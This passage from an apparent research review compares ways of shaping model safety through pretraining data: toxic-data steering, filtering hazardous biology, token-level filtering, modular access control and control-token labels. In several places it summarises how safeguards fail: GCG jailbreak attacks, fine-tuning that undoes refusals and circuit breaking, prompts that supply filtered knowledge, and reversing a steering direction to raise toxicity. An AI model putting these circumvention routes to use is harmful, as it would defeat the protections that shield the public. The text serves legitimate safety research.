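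| Clean | Medium steering | 2.72 | 28.31 | 20.41 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 2.88 | 19.82 | 13.33 |
| 10% toxic | None | 2.62 | 49.50 | 46.08 |
| 10% toxic | Prompting | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 2.65 | 16.25 | 20.09 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 2.85 | 8.19 | 14.28 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 3.23 | 2.63 | 7.11 |

With weak steering, the ToxiGen score is 36.30 for the clean model and 16.25 for the 10% model. This comparison doesn't account for fluency, which the same steering strength can harm more in one model than in the other. Strong steering raises loss by 0.28 in the clean model and by 0.61 in the 10% model, whose perplexity goes from about 14 to about 25, a large drop in fluency. A developer wants to know how much steering reduces toxicity for a given loss of fluency, so it makes more sense to compare toxicity at equal fluency, or fluency at equal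 toxicity. *GAPS* (2026), a study of steering methods, compares perplexity at matched levels of toxicity.

The 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have nearly equal losses, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

The 10% toxic-data model compares better with the clean model when steering is weaker. At a loss of 2.65, interpolating linearly between the clean model's weak and medium steering results gives about 34.5 on ToxiGen and 23.9 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 10% model scores 16.25 and 20.09. Toxic pretraining therefore gives a large advantage on ToxiGen at both levels of loss, but on RealToxicityPrompts it gives an advantage of about four points at the lower loss and none at the higher one.

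There are at least three possible reasons for the gap between the two tests. First, Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen texts. If the steering directions come from those probes, as the paper implies, ToxiGen is close to the data used to find them, and RealToxicityPrompts is the better test of whether the control generalises. Second, the added posts may resemble ToxiGen, whose toxic statements attack ethnic and sexual minorities, more than they resemble general web text. Third, Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models tend to change the subject when a prompt is in a minority dialect. A steered model might similarly stop talking about minorities, which would lower its ToxiGen score even though it had not learned to discuss them decently. Human ratings of the steered text would help to show whether this happens.

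### Prompting, post-training and attacks

Prompting provides cleaner evidence than steering because it barely raised the loss, which was 2.62 for both models. When prompted, the 10% model was less toxic than the clean model by 3 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts. The instruction hardly changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts.

Li and colleagues also applied supervised fine-tuning to the models, using general instruction data. Afterward, the clean model scored 39.27 on ToxiGen and the 10% model 37.62. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 28.00 and 25.78 respectively. These differences are small, but the 10% model had started out much more toxic. Fine-tuning therefore changed its ToxiGen score by about 12 points and the clean model's by only 2.

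DPO produced a much larger gap. The clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02, with almost the same loss (2.71 and 2.73 respectively). Even the model with 5% toxic data was less toxic than the clean one on both tests, and its loss was marginally lower. This is the paper's best support for the claim that toxic pretraining helps later control, because the improvement appears on both tests, comes with almost no increase in loss, and does not depend on a probe.

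It is unclear why DPO benefits so much more than supervised fine-tuning. One guess, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that a model that already represents toxicity well can identify it by comparing the preferred and rejected replies in DPO, while supervised fine-tuning offers no such comparison.

The attack results are weaker. Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for a string that breaks a model's defences, on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model, so toxic pretraining gave no protection by itself. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, a difference of 15 successful attacks out of 200. Chance could explain this difference, since its 95% interval is about −2 to 17 percentage points if the two sets of outcomes are treated as independent. This is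 also the least fair comparison, because at this steering strength the 10% model's loss is 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. An attack may fail on the 10% model simply because the model has become worse at writing coherent text.

### How far the result reaches

Li and colleagues have good evidence that some 4chan text made small models respond better to prompting and DPO, and more mixed evidence about steering. They write that they give "a definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, but their evidence better supports the more careful advice they give elsewhere in the paper, which is to find the right amount empirically and not to use as much as 25%.

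The design lacks a comparison with other kinds of extra text. The 10% model trained on about 2 billion more tokens than the clean model. Quantity alone probably does not explain the benefit, since the 10% base model predicts web text slightly worse than the clean one. But forum posts are also more informal, shorter and more conversational than C4, and training on text with those traits might make a model respond better to instructions. A control run with the same number of tokens from a civil forum would show how much of the effect comes from toxicity.

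The choice of forum also matters, because almost all the toxic text in these runs came from 4chan, which has a recognisable style. The models may have learned toxicity and that style together, as a single mode of writing that is easy to find and suppress. On the web at large, toxic text turns up in novels, court records, song lyrics and news comments, and a single direction may not cover all of it. Developers probably most need to know whether the result holds for a natural mixture of toxic text, because few would consider adding 4chan to a corpus, and their usual decision is whether to delete toxic text that is already there. The result also provides no evidence about hazardous knowledge.

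The early steering results of Welbl and colleagues cover a lower range of toxicity than those of Li and colleagues. The unfiltered corpus in Welbl and colleagues' study was C4, the source of Li and colleagues' clean baseline. Welbl and colleagues found that cutting toxic documents from 0.6% to almost none left the model about as easy to steer, while Li and colleagues found that raising them from roughly 0.6% to 10% made it easier to steer. Both results can hold if models get better at recognizing toxic text only after seeing a substantial amount of it. Neither study tests the 2% to 4% range where real web collections lie, though Li and colleagues' 5% runs come close.

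Independent replications and published rebuttals of the 4chan experiment are hard to find. Because the experiment used only two training runs per setting, a replication would be useful even at the same scale, and more useful with a second source of toxic text.

### Share or amount

In the runs of Li and colleagues, the share of toxic text and its total amount rise together. It matters a great deal to a large developer which one produces the benefit. The model trained on 10% toxic text saw about 2 billion toxic tokens. If the amount matters, as the results of Merullo and colleagues suggest for factual relations, a developer could filter out 98% of the toxic text in a six-trillion-token corpus that is 2% toxic and still have as much as the 10% model did. If the share matters, the large corpus's 2% is below the most beneficial share even before filtering.

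Nobody seems to have separated the two for steering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did so for harmful output in *No Safe Dose*, but they studied image generators, not language models. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections of captioned images that differed in size and in the share of images showing unsafe content, such as violence or nudity. They generated 10,000 images from each model, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

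As the unsafe share of the training images rose from 0% to 1.2%, 5% and 9.6%, the unsafe share of the output rose from 16.6% to 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4%. To separate share from amount, Friedrich and colleagues placed the same 96,000 unsafe images in collections of 8 million and 1 million. The model trained on the larger collection produced 20.6% unsafe images, and the one trained on the smaller collection produced 26.2%. When the unsafe share was fixed at 1.2%, collections of 1 million and 8 million gave almost the same result. Unsafe output therefore depended on the share of unsafe images rather than the amount, at least above some minimum size. The quality of a model's internal representation could still depend on the amount, so the amount might still matter for control.

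Despite its title, *No Safe Dose* does not directly rebut the idea that bad data can help, because it does not test whether models with more unsafe data are easier to steer. Li and colleagues also found that the base model gets worse with every step up to 20%, but their claim is about what happens after a developer intervenes.

One part of the image study comes close to an intervention. Image generators use a text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. Friedrich and colleagues retrained their models with SafeCLIP, a version of the ordinary CLIP encoder modified to suppress unsafe meanings. This lowered unsafe output from 14.7% to 9.6% for the model trained without unsafe images, and from 18.5% to 13.0% for the model trained with 1.2% unsafe images. SafeCLIP helped both models about equally, so the cleaner model kept its lead. If unsafe data made models more responsive to this kind of control,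 the lead should have shrunk noticeably. This is a loose parallel to steering a finished language model, because the dose of unsafe images was small and the encoder was present from the start of training.

The image results also match two predictions of the ignorance explanation. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe, so filtering made a difference only against adversarial prompts. The filtered model also remained the safest after further training, though its advantage shrank. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive, safe images, unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points for the fully filtered model (from 16.6% to 25.3%) and by 4.4 to 6.0 points for the other large-collection models. They suggest that such fine-tuning makes images more realistic in general, including unsafe ones.

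Even after Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, a surprisingly high 13.6% of the model's output was unsafe. They conclude that the model can combine individually safe parts into unsafe images. A language model can presumably also compose insults from individually harmless words.

### Rewriting toxic text or training against it

Instead of deleting toxic passages or keeping them unchanged, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite them to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning. Their system prompts one language model for a polite version and compares its word choices, token by token, with those of a small model trained on hate speech. Where the small model strongly favours a token, the system makes that token less likely. It produces several versions and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with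 similarity to the original.

After Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on rewritten hate speech, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 42% to 18%. GPT2-XL had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, so this shows that rewritten text can correct a model but doesn't show what happens to a model that never sees the originals. The same classifier helped choose the rewrites and scored the final output, which may make the improvement look larger than it is. If the recognition explanation is right, a corpus rewritten from the start would have the same drawback as a filtered one.

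Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, keep the toxic text and train the model against it. They first estimate how much each training token contributes to toxic output. For this they use influence functions, a mathematical approximation of how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training data counted for slightly more. A token scores high if it makes toxic continuations more likely without doing the same for harmless ones. They select up to 2% of all tokens in this way, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones. If $T$ is the set of selected positions in a document, training lowers

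$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}).$$

The first sum is the ordinary prediction loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training pushes the model to give the selected tokens a low probability. The constant $\lambda$, which Coalson and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of this penalty.

Coalson and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text, which they repeated four times. For the largest Pythia model they pretrained, the average maximum toxicity over 25 continuations was 0.585 with ordinary training, 0.375 with toxic documents filtered out, and 0.118 with the penalty. Filtering did not raise perplexity, and they kept the corpus the same size by replacing the filtered documents with clean ones. This suggests that much of the loss of fluency that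 Welbl and colleagues found came from shrinking the corpus. The penalty raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2.

DPO lowered the toxicity of the ordinary model from 0.585 to 0.437 and that of the penalised model from 0.118 to 0.097. As in the 4chan experiment, DPO had a larger effect on the model that started out more toxic, but here that model also finished more toxic. Coalson and colleagues did not apply DPO to their filtered models, which would have been the closest check on Li and colleagues' results.

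A steering test by Coalson and colleagues suggests that the penalty does not leave a model ignorant of toxicity. Some of their other evidence fits the ignorance explanation better. They describe their method as one that prevents models from learning toxic representations, and they found that the middle layers of the penalised model gave toxic words almost no probability. For the steering test, they computed a toxicity direction from the difference between the model's average activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts. Adding this direction to the penalised model's activations had no effect, but subtracting it raised the toxicity measures to 1.0, the maximum. In the ordinary model, the same range of shifts moved them only between 0.47 and 0.69.

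The penalised model therefore does represent toxicity, and uses that representation to suppress toxic words. It learned this from toxic text that came with a signal to avoid it, which suggests that it avoids toxicity by recognising it rather than by being ignorant of it. The method also helped against adversarial prompts. In a smaller model, GCG attacks produced toxic text in 22% of cases, compared with roughly 40% for the ordinary and DPO-trained models. But such strong control is a danger, because anyone with access to the activations could reverse it and make the model more toxic than one with no protection.

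The penalty also worked on models that had already completed ordinary pretraining. Training with it for about 400 million more tokens, a tenth of the original amount, greatly reduced toxicity and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. Applying the penalty late was nearly as effective as applying it from the start and reduced fluency much less, so developers can add this kind of control after ordinary pretraining.

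## Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge

People can be abusive without a language model's help, so a developer can reasonably let a model learn abusive language and then train it not to use it. This approach is riskier for instructions for making a weapon, because refusal training leaves them stored in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can undo the usual safeguards. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies, so it is safest to act before the model learns the instructions.

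### Filtering biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They tried to keep "proxy knowledge" out of the training data, their term for expert knowledge of virology and related biology that is safe enough for open research but close to what a weapon-maker would need.

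Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the unwanted topics. The second used a small classifier to determine which flagged documents to delete. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. On a test set that mixed research papers with web pages, the keywords caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents they flagged were harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

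O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. Three other language models picked the right answer about half the time from the options alone, so the researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three got right in this way and kept the other 868. In a second version of the test, the model is shown only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table gives the results in per cent, with general ability as the average of four standard tests.

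| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75 | 25.19 | 56.22 |

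When the answer options were hidden, every filtered model scored close to chance. When the options were shown, the filtered models kept between 50% and 65% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that may reflect skill at ruling out wrong options rather than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions, and both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with exams does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. Filtering did not consistently reduce general ability. But even the unfiltered model is weak, because the researchers only trained it until it scored above 50% on the full test.

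O'Brien and colleagues also tested resistance to tampering by training the finished models further on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. They report that the filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and were over ten times more resistant than models with the post-training safeguards they compared. The main such safeguard was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble the activations that hazardous text produces. The two methods differed even more clearly under benign fine-tuning, where further training on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. The filtered models lack the hazardous knowledge, so they don't depend on a learned safeguard that unrelated training could undo.

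The researchers also tried to misinform the models, rather than only keep them ignorant, by adding documents with false biology to midtraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text taught the models to guess better.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, excluding from one model's data any document that a classifier judged harmful. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). They describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy fell from 8.7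 points above guessing to 5.8. They found no significant drop on tests of harmless knowledge, including general chemistry and biology.

The results of Chen and colleagues are closer to those of O'Brien and colleagues than the absolute drop of 2.9 points makes them look. Measured in the same way, O'Brien and colleagues' four filters in the table removed 35% to 50% of the lead over guessing when the options were shown. However, the question sets differ, and Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether further training or a helpful prompt would restore the lost ability.

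Their best-scoring classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the combined filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge and even increased it slightly. They think this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They also propose filtering out descriptions of AI misbehaviour, which raises different questions from filtering information about weapons.

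### Deleting tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is an imprecise way to remove knowledge from a corpus. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still misses medical passages in documents about other subjects.

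They therefore trained a classifier to judge individual tokens and compared two ways of using it. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. In models with 521 million parameters, the token and document classifiers could both raise the loss on medical text to the same level, but the token classifier did less damage to the model's performance on biology.

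To study scale, Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each with roughly the amount of data that makes best use of its computing budget. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ reaches a certain loss on medical text. From the results of the unfiltered models, one can estimate the smaller amount of compute $C_b$ at which ordinary training would reach the same loss. The slowdown is

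$$\frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Prediction loss is a slightly unfair measure here because loss masking acts on it directly, so Rathi and Radford also asked the largest models questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and kept their scores on subjects outside biology. On questions about common health worries, models with token filtering answered correctly about 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, and one of them attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

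It is uncertain whether filtering keeps getting more effective at the scale of commercial models. A filter that misses a fixed share of the hazardous text lets more of it through as the corpus grows. Merullo and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model could learn star facts from a few dozen mentions, and Rathi and Radford themselves say that very capable models might learn from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the same uncertainty and mentions that one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an openly released OpenAI model.

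### Filtering early or late

A developer would save effort by filtering only the midtraining data, which is a small part of the total. O'Brien and colleagues varied the strictness of the filter separately in each stage, and the table shows that it made little difference which stage got the stricter one. They did not train a model with a filter in midtraining alone. However, they published the unfiltered model as it stood before midtraining, so someone else could run this experiment by training that model on only 50 billion more tokens.

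Rathi and Radford come closer to an answer by starting training on unfiltered text and turning on loss masking at different points, in models of up to 521 million parameters. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, and waiting until near the end made it far less effective still. This is what we would expect if the ignorance explanation is right, because leaving something out of later data does little to remove it once a model has learned it.

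Timing has a different effect when training actively suppresses the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the corpus from the start and, at regular intervals, took a training step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Models resisted retraining on medical data better when these steps began 60% of the way through training than when they began at the start. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model has not yet separated medicine from other subjects early in training, so early suppression damages features it needs for those subjects. In the 521-million-parameter model, the early start gave about 85% of the late start's resistance and did less harm to biology and general knowledge, so suppression may work earlier in training for larger models.

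Coalson and colleagues similarly found that, for toxicity, a penalty applied after ordinary pretraining worked nearly as well as one applied throughout. It seems that deletion has to come early, but suppression may work better once the model has a distinct representation to suppress.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A developer who removes a subject from the pretraining data still wants the model to say it can't help with questions about that subject, rather than invent an answer such as a false cause of botulism. The recognition explanation suggests this should be hard to teach. Rathi and Radford tested this prediction by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then testing them on new questions of both kinds.

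The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering gave the worst result, because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The headline finding that token-level filtering makes refusal training easier therefore holds for token removal but not for loss masking.

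Even so, the finding seems to contradict the work on toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at identifying it, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on more 4chan text often responded better to later control. Rathi and Radford argue that recognising toxic text is harder than refusing medical questions. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect that similar words were rare in its training data. To recognise an insult, it has to classify words that were common there in other contexts, which is harder if the data contained little abuse.

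Their probes give this answer some support. Linear probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. A model can therefore recognise a subject it has learned almost nothing about. The researchers then trained probes to separate two branches of medicine, neurology and infectious disease. If filtered models recognise medical text by its unfamiliarity, they should do badly on this test, because both branches are unfamiliar. The token-filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered model, and also worse than the document-filtered one. But this test used only models of 61 million parameters, the smallest size, at which token filtering also hurt the easier classification most. The gap on the second test might also close with scale.

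The differences between the filtering methods fit the same account. Removal keeps medical words out of the model's input, which should make them stand out most. Loss masking leaves them in the input, so they are less novel. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through the remaining text, which may make medical text harder to distinguish from other text. The evidence for this last explanation is weaker, however, because part of the document-filtered model's failure came from the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, that model rarely refused ordinary questions.

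Another possible explanation is that the unfiltered model has a strong learned tendency to answer medical questions, which refusal training has to overcome. A model that never learned medicine lacks this tendency, so it might refuse more readily even if it did not detect anything unfamiliar. Testing the models on another subject they had never seen would help to decide between the explanations, because models that refuse whatever is unfamiliar should refuse that too. Applying token removal to toxic text would be another good test, since it should not make abuse easier to refuse if Rathi and Radford are right.

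For developers, the weak result on branches of medicine matters more than the good result on medicine as a whole, because they may want a model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus more infectious. That requires separating safe from harmful requests within virology. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering does not allow such fine control across several deleted subjects.

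### Removing a capability and removing a tone

O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the attack results. They found that models from Maini and colleagues, trained on data filtered for general harmfulness, did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. They suggest that exposure to bad data may help with propensities, such as a toxic tone or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from few documents, so deleting those documents can work. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise judge that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours.

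This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it relies on comparisons between studies that differ in model size, data and tests. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford compared filtering toxic text with filtering technical knowledge in otherwise identical models. Some texts also fall between the two categories. For example, a guide to defrauding pensioners contains some technique and a lot of toxic attitude, and it is not obvious which rule would apply to it.

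### The price of relearning

Estimates of how well filtering withstands retraining depend on the measure used. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering over ten times more resistant than post-training safeguards. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed only about 1.5 times as much medical retraining after document filtering as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. After token removal, they needed 13 times as much as after RMU. Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining a model needed to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one, which it may do long before it can answer expert questions.

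Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of measure. Their filtered model of about 1 billion parameters matched the unfiltered one after training on 0.10 million tokens of medical text. With suppression added, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and general prediction barely got worse. The relative gain is large, but 2 million tokens is only about twenty novels' worth of text.

Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of pretraining data costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the data hurt larger models more than smaller ones, but about 80 dollars of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. From the results of O'Brien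 and colleagues, they estimated that the training needed for recovery would cost under 100 dollars.

That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the harder part. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and those are deliberately harmless. Filtering may therefore stop people who lack expert material but do much less against those who have it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that even perfect filtering does not guarantee slow relearning, because removing the data does not determine how easily the model learns from it later.

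### When someone supplies the knowledge

People can get around a filtered model's ignorance without retraining it, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each question along with the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well because they could still understand and use the information in the abstract, and nothing in their training had taught them to treat such a passage differently from any other.

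Adding circuit breaking to data filtering made models resist answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But circuit breaking requires training with hazardous text, so the developer has to reintroduce some of the removed material as examples of what to suppress. No combination of safeguards held up when a model was both trained further and given a passage in the prompt.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is asking, which would let the company control who can use that knowledge.

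*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar switch inside the model. Its method, GRAM, needs labels on the hazardous text to determine which parameters are updated, but the model does not read them as it would a control token. Each hazardous subject has its own small module. Training on text about that subject always updates the module, but updates the shared parameters only part of the time. The developer can later delete the module or leave it in for trusted users. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models without the module performed much like models trained on filtered data, and they resisted a small amount of retraining about as well. When only some of the hazardous text had labels, GRAM removed far more of the hazardous capability than filtering did.

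Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because each training run produces one fixed set of abilities, whereas a GRAM model with four modules has 16 possible configurations. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products, and the experiments measured only how well the models predict text. A proposal called Token Inoculation would also keep hazardous text in the training data, but mark it so that the model itself learns to treat it differently.

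Deleting a module or filtering the data limits what anyone can get out of the model, including an attacker with full access to its parameters. Neither method teaches the model how to behave if it later acquires the knowledge. If a user pastes in the missing protocol, or retrains the model on it, the model has no learned response on that subject for the developer to strengthen or steer, unless post-training taught it one.

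## Experiments that tag toxic text with control tokens

A developer can keep toxic text in the corpus and label it. In the simplest version, a classifier scores each piece of text, and the developer inserts a special token before it to mark its class, such as "toxic" or "clean". The model trains on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token loss and learns what kind of text tends to follow each token. At use time, the developer puts the "clean" token before the prompt. By the mixture argument, the model should then predict only clean text, however provocative the prompt is. In *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, the model predicts the warning token itself.

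### From source codes to toxicity tokens

The method began as a way to control topic and style. Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained *CTRL* (2019), a 1.6-billion-parameter model, on texts that each began with a code $c$, so it learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text $x$ given its code, instead of $p(x)$. CTRL had around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced PPLM steering. Most codes recorded where a text came from, so assigning them needed no classifier. *BOLD* (2021), a test of bias in generated text, traces one code to English Wikipedia and two others to Reddit forums.

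Gehman and colleagues tested how well such a code controls toxicity. Without a prompt, CTRL produced clearly less toxic text under its Wikipedia code than under its code for general web pages. Prompts removed most of this advantage. Under the Wikipedia code, 82% of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with 85% under the web code. For non-toxic prompts, the shares were 44% and 50%. Perhaps this is because few Wikipedia articles open like an abusive forum post, so the model had little chance to learn how to continue such text under that code.

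One experiment tested toxicity labels on a small GPT-2 model that had already trained on 40 gigabytes of unlabelled web text. The model trained further on about 150,000 documents, a random sample of which had a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token at the start. Supplying the "nontoxic" token when generating text lowered the share of toxic prompts with a toxic continuation only from 88% to 84%. Further training on non-toxic documents alone lowered it to 59%.

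This is limited evidence against labels, because there were few of them and they were added late in training. GPT-2's original corpus had about 8 million documents, more than 50 times the number that were labelled. The model had already learned from that corpus to infer from a prompt whether abuse was likely, so a label added little useful information.

### Labels on every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of pretraining. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. Labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, probably because sentence labels give the model many examples of a harmless sentence,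 marked "good", following an abusive one. Document labels rarely provide such examples, and the developer relies on this combination when a prompt is abusive.

Korbak and colleagues list a strict threshold of 0.00056, apparently a probability of toxicity, so a sentence could get the "bad" token while being far from abusive. A strict threshold keeps the "good" class almost free of toxic text. Labelling also loses less harmless text than deletion would, because the model still trains on the harmless sentences tagged "bad".

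They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways to use the same scores. Filtering dropped documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest to reach the same token count. Unlikelihood training used the ordinary loss on good sentences but minimized $-\log(1-p)$ for each token in bad ones, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This pushes $p$ down, much like the penalty that Coalson and colleagues later used.

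The remaining two methods come from reinforcement learning and give better-scoring text more weight. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each sentence by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is minus the probability of toxicity and $\beta$ is a constant. Advantage-weighted regression instead compares $R$ with a running estimate of the reward at each token. Both methods reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model much less capable. Reward-weighted regression may have had little effect because its weights differ too little between toxic and harmless text. With $\beta = 1$, the setting for toxicity, the most toxic sentence possible still gets $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one.

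Conditional training did best overall. When the models generated 4,096 texts without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a 13-fold reduction. Korbak and colleagues also trained models to avoid generating personal information, such as names and email addresses, and to write Python code in a standard style. Conditional training greatly reduced personal information, but filtering did better on code style.

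The experiments measured ability partly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training had the best combination of low toxicity and closeness to GPT-3. The table shows how well the models from the toxicity experiments did after fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

| Pretraining method | Average GLUE score |
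|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 |

The first three scores have standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so this test barely distinguishes labels from filtering. Filtering lowered the toxicity model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training slightly raised it. Labels therefore have a small advantage over filtering on toxicity.

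The theory gives a reason to expect a close result. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, writes the distribution that conditional training approximates as

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x).$$

Given the non-toxic token, the model learns to produce ordinary web text, reweighted by how likely the classifier is to label it non-toxic. Filtering trains the model on nearly the same distribution, so, as in the mixture argument, the two methods should control the output about equally well. The main advantage of labels would be whatever general ability the model gains from the text that filtering would remove.

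### Adversarial prompts

To test the models under attack, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, write prompts likely to draw out offensive text. Over ten rounds, they gave it examples of the prompts that had worked best so far, and it wrote more like them. The three strongest prompts listed for the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. Filtering and conditional training were among the most robust methods, but the attacks became more effective with each round, with no sign of levelling off.

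Unlikelihood training resisted these attacks best by a wide margin, with an average toxicity of at most 0.008 for its strongest prompts. But that model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, and the method gave the least protection against leaks of personal information. The penalty of Coalson and colleagues showed a similar trade-off.

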